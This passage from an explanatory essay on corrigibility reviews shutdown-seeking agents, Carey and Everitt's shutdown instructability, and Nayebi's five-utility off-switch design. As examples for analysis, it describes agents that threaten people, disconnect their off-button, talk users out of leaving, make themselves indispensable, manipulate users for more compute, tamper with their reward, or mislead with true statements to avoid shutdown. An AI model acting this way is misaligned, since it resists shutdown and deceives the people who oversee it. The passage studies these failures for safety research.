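This is reassuring if the agent wants only to shut down and people notice its threats in time, but if they let it shut down early, they also lose its work. An agent that expected people to give in to threats might find threatening them easier than doing its tasks. Its designers also have to give it exactly the right goal. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that training might produce an agent that cares about pressing the button rather than shutting down. That agent would have a reason to disconnect the button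 so it could keep pressing it.

### Judging an agent by what it does

The conditions in the 2015 paper concern what an agent has a reason to do. Carey and Everitt propose a standard called *shutdown instructability*, which is based on what the agent does and doesn't require it to have a utility function. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might talk the person out of leaving, or open a new chat window after being told to stop.

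An agent meets their standard with a particular person if it shuts down completely when that person asks, ensures that the person is *vigilant*, and is *cautious*. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them. An agent is cautious if shutting it down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level. The caution condition addresses agents that make themselves indispensable. If the greenhouse machine had let the gardener's skills decay, so that switching it off meant losing the crop, a perfectly vigilant owner might never switch it off.

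They prove that such an agent does the person no harm on average. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and it does. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than neutral.

The proof requires the person to supervise the agent constantly, which is a heavy burden. It also allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that such an agent could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, as long as the user was better off overall.

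### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi returns to the five conditions and claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. He begins with a negative result. According to his proposition, no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward stream can meet all five conditions in every environment with three features: switching off brings zero reward forever, some catastrophes bring positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to raise it permanently above twice the normal maximum.

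His alternative gives the agent five separate utilities. In order of priority, they cover deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He adds them up after multiplying each by a weight, with the weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh deference.

For example, suppose the task utility lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that waits for approval gets +1 for deference instead of −1, a gain of 2 × 7 = 14. In Nayebi's inequality, truthfulness, caution and the task can together count against waiting by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the agent waits.

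His negative result rules out an ordinary reward stream in environments where the agent can tamper with it and where catastrophes increase reward. It does not rule out all single utility functions, because the total in his design is still a single number for each outcome. The design also changes what it means to maximise *U*_N "otherwise", because the agent pursues the task only after satisfying the four utilities above it.

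Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single round of the game satisfies every condition except the one about helpers, which can't be tested in a single round. A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It allows for imperfect learning and planning, and puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation but doesn't rule one out. Nayebi also shows that an agent can meet the single-round conditions and still do more harm than good, so he adds Carey and Everitt's assumptions about vigilance and caution to guarantee a benefit.

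The old objection to penalties applies here because the guarantees depend on how well the utilities are defined. Nayebi counts a message as truthful if it is true of the world and of what the agent has observed. The greenhouse machine's remark that July's electricity bill was lower than January's would pass that test, even though the machine made it to mislead the owner. The utility for avoiding irreversible effects would discourage the remark only if the designers had made that utility sensitive to changes in how likely the owner is to press the button.
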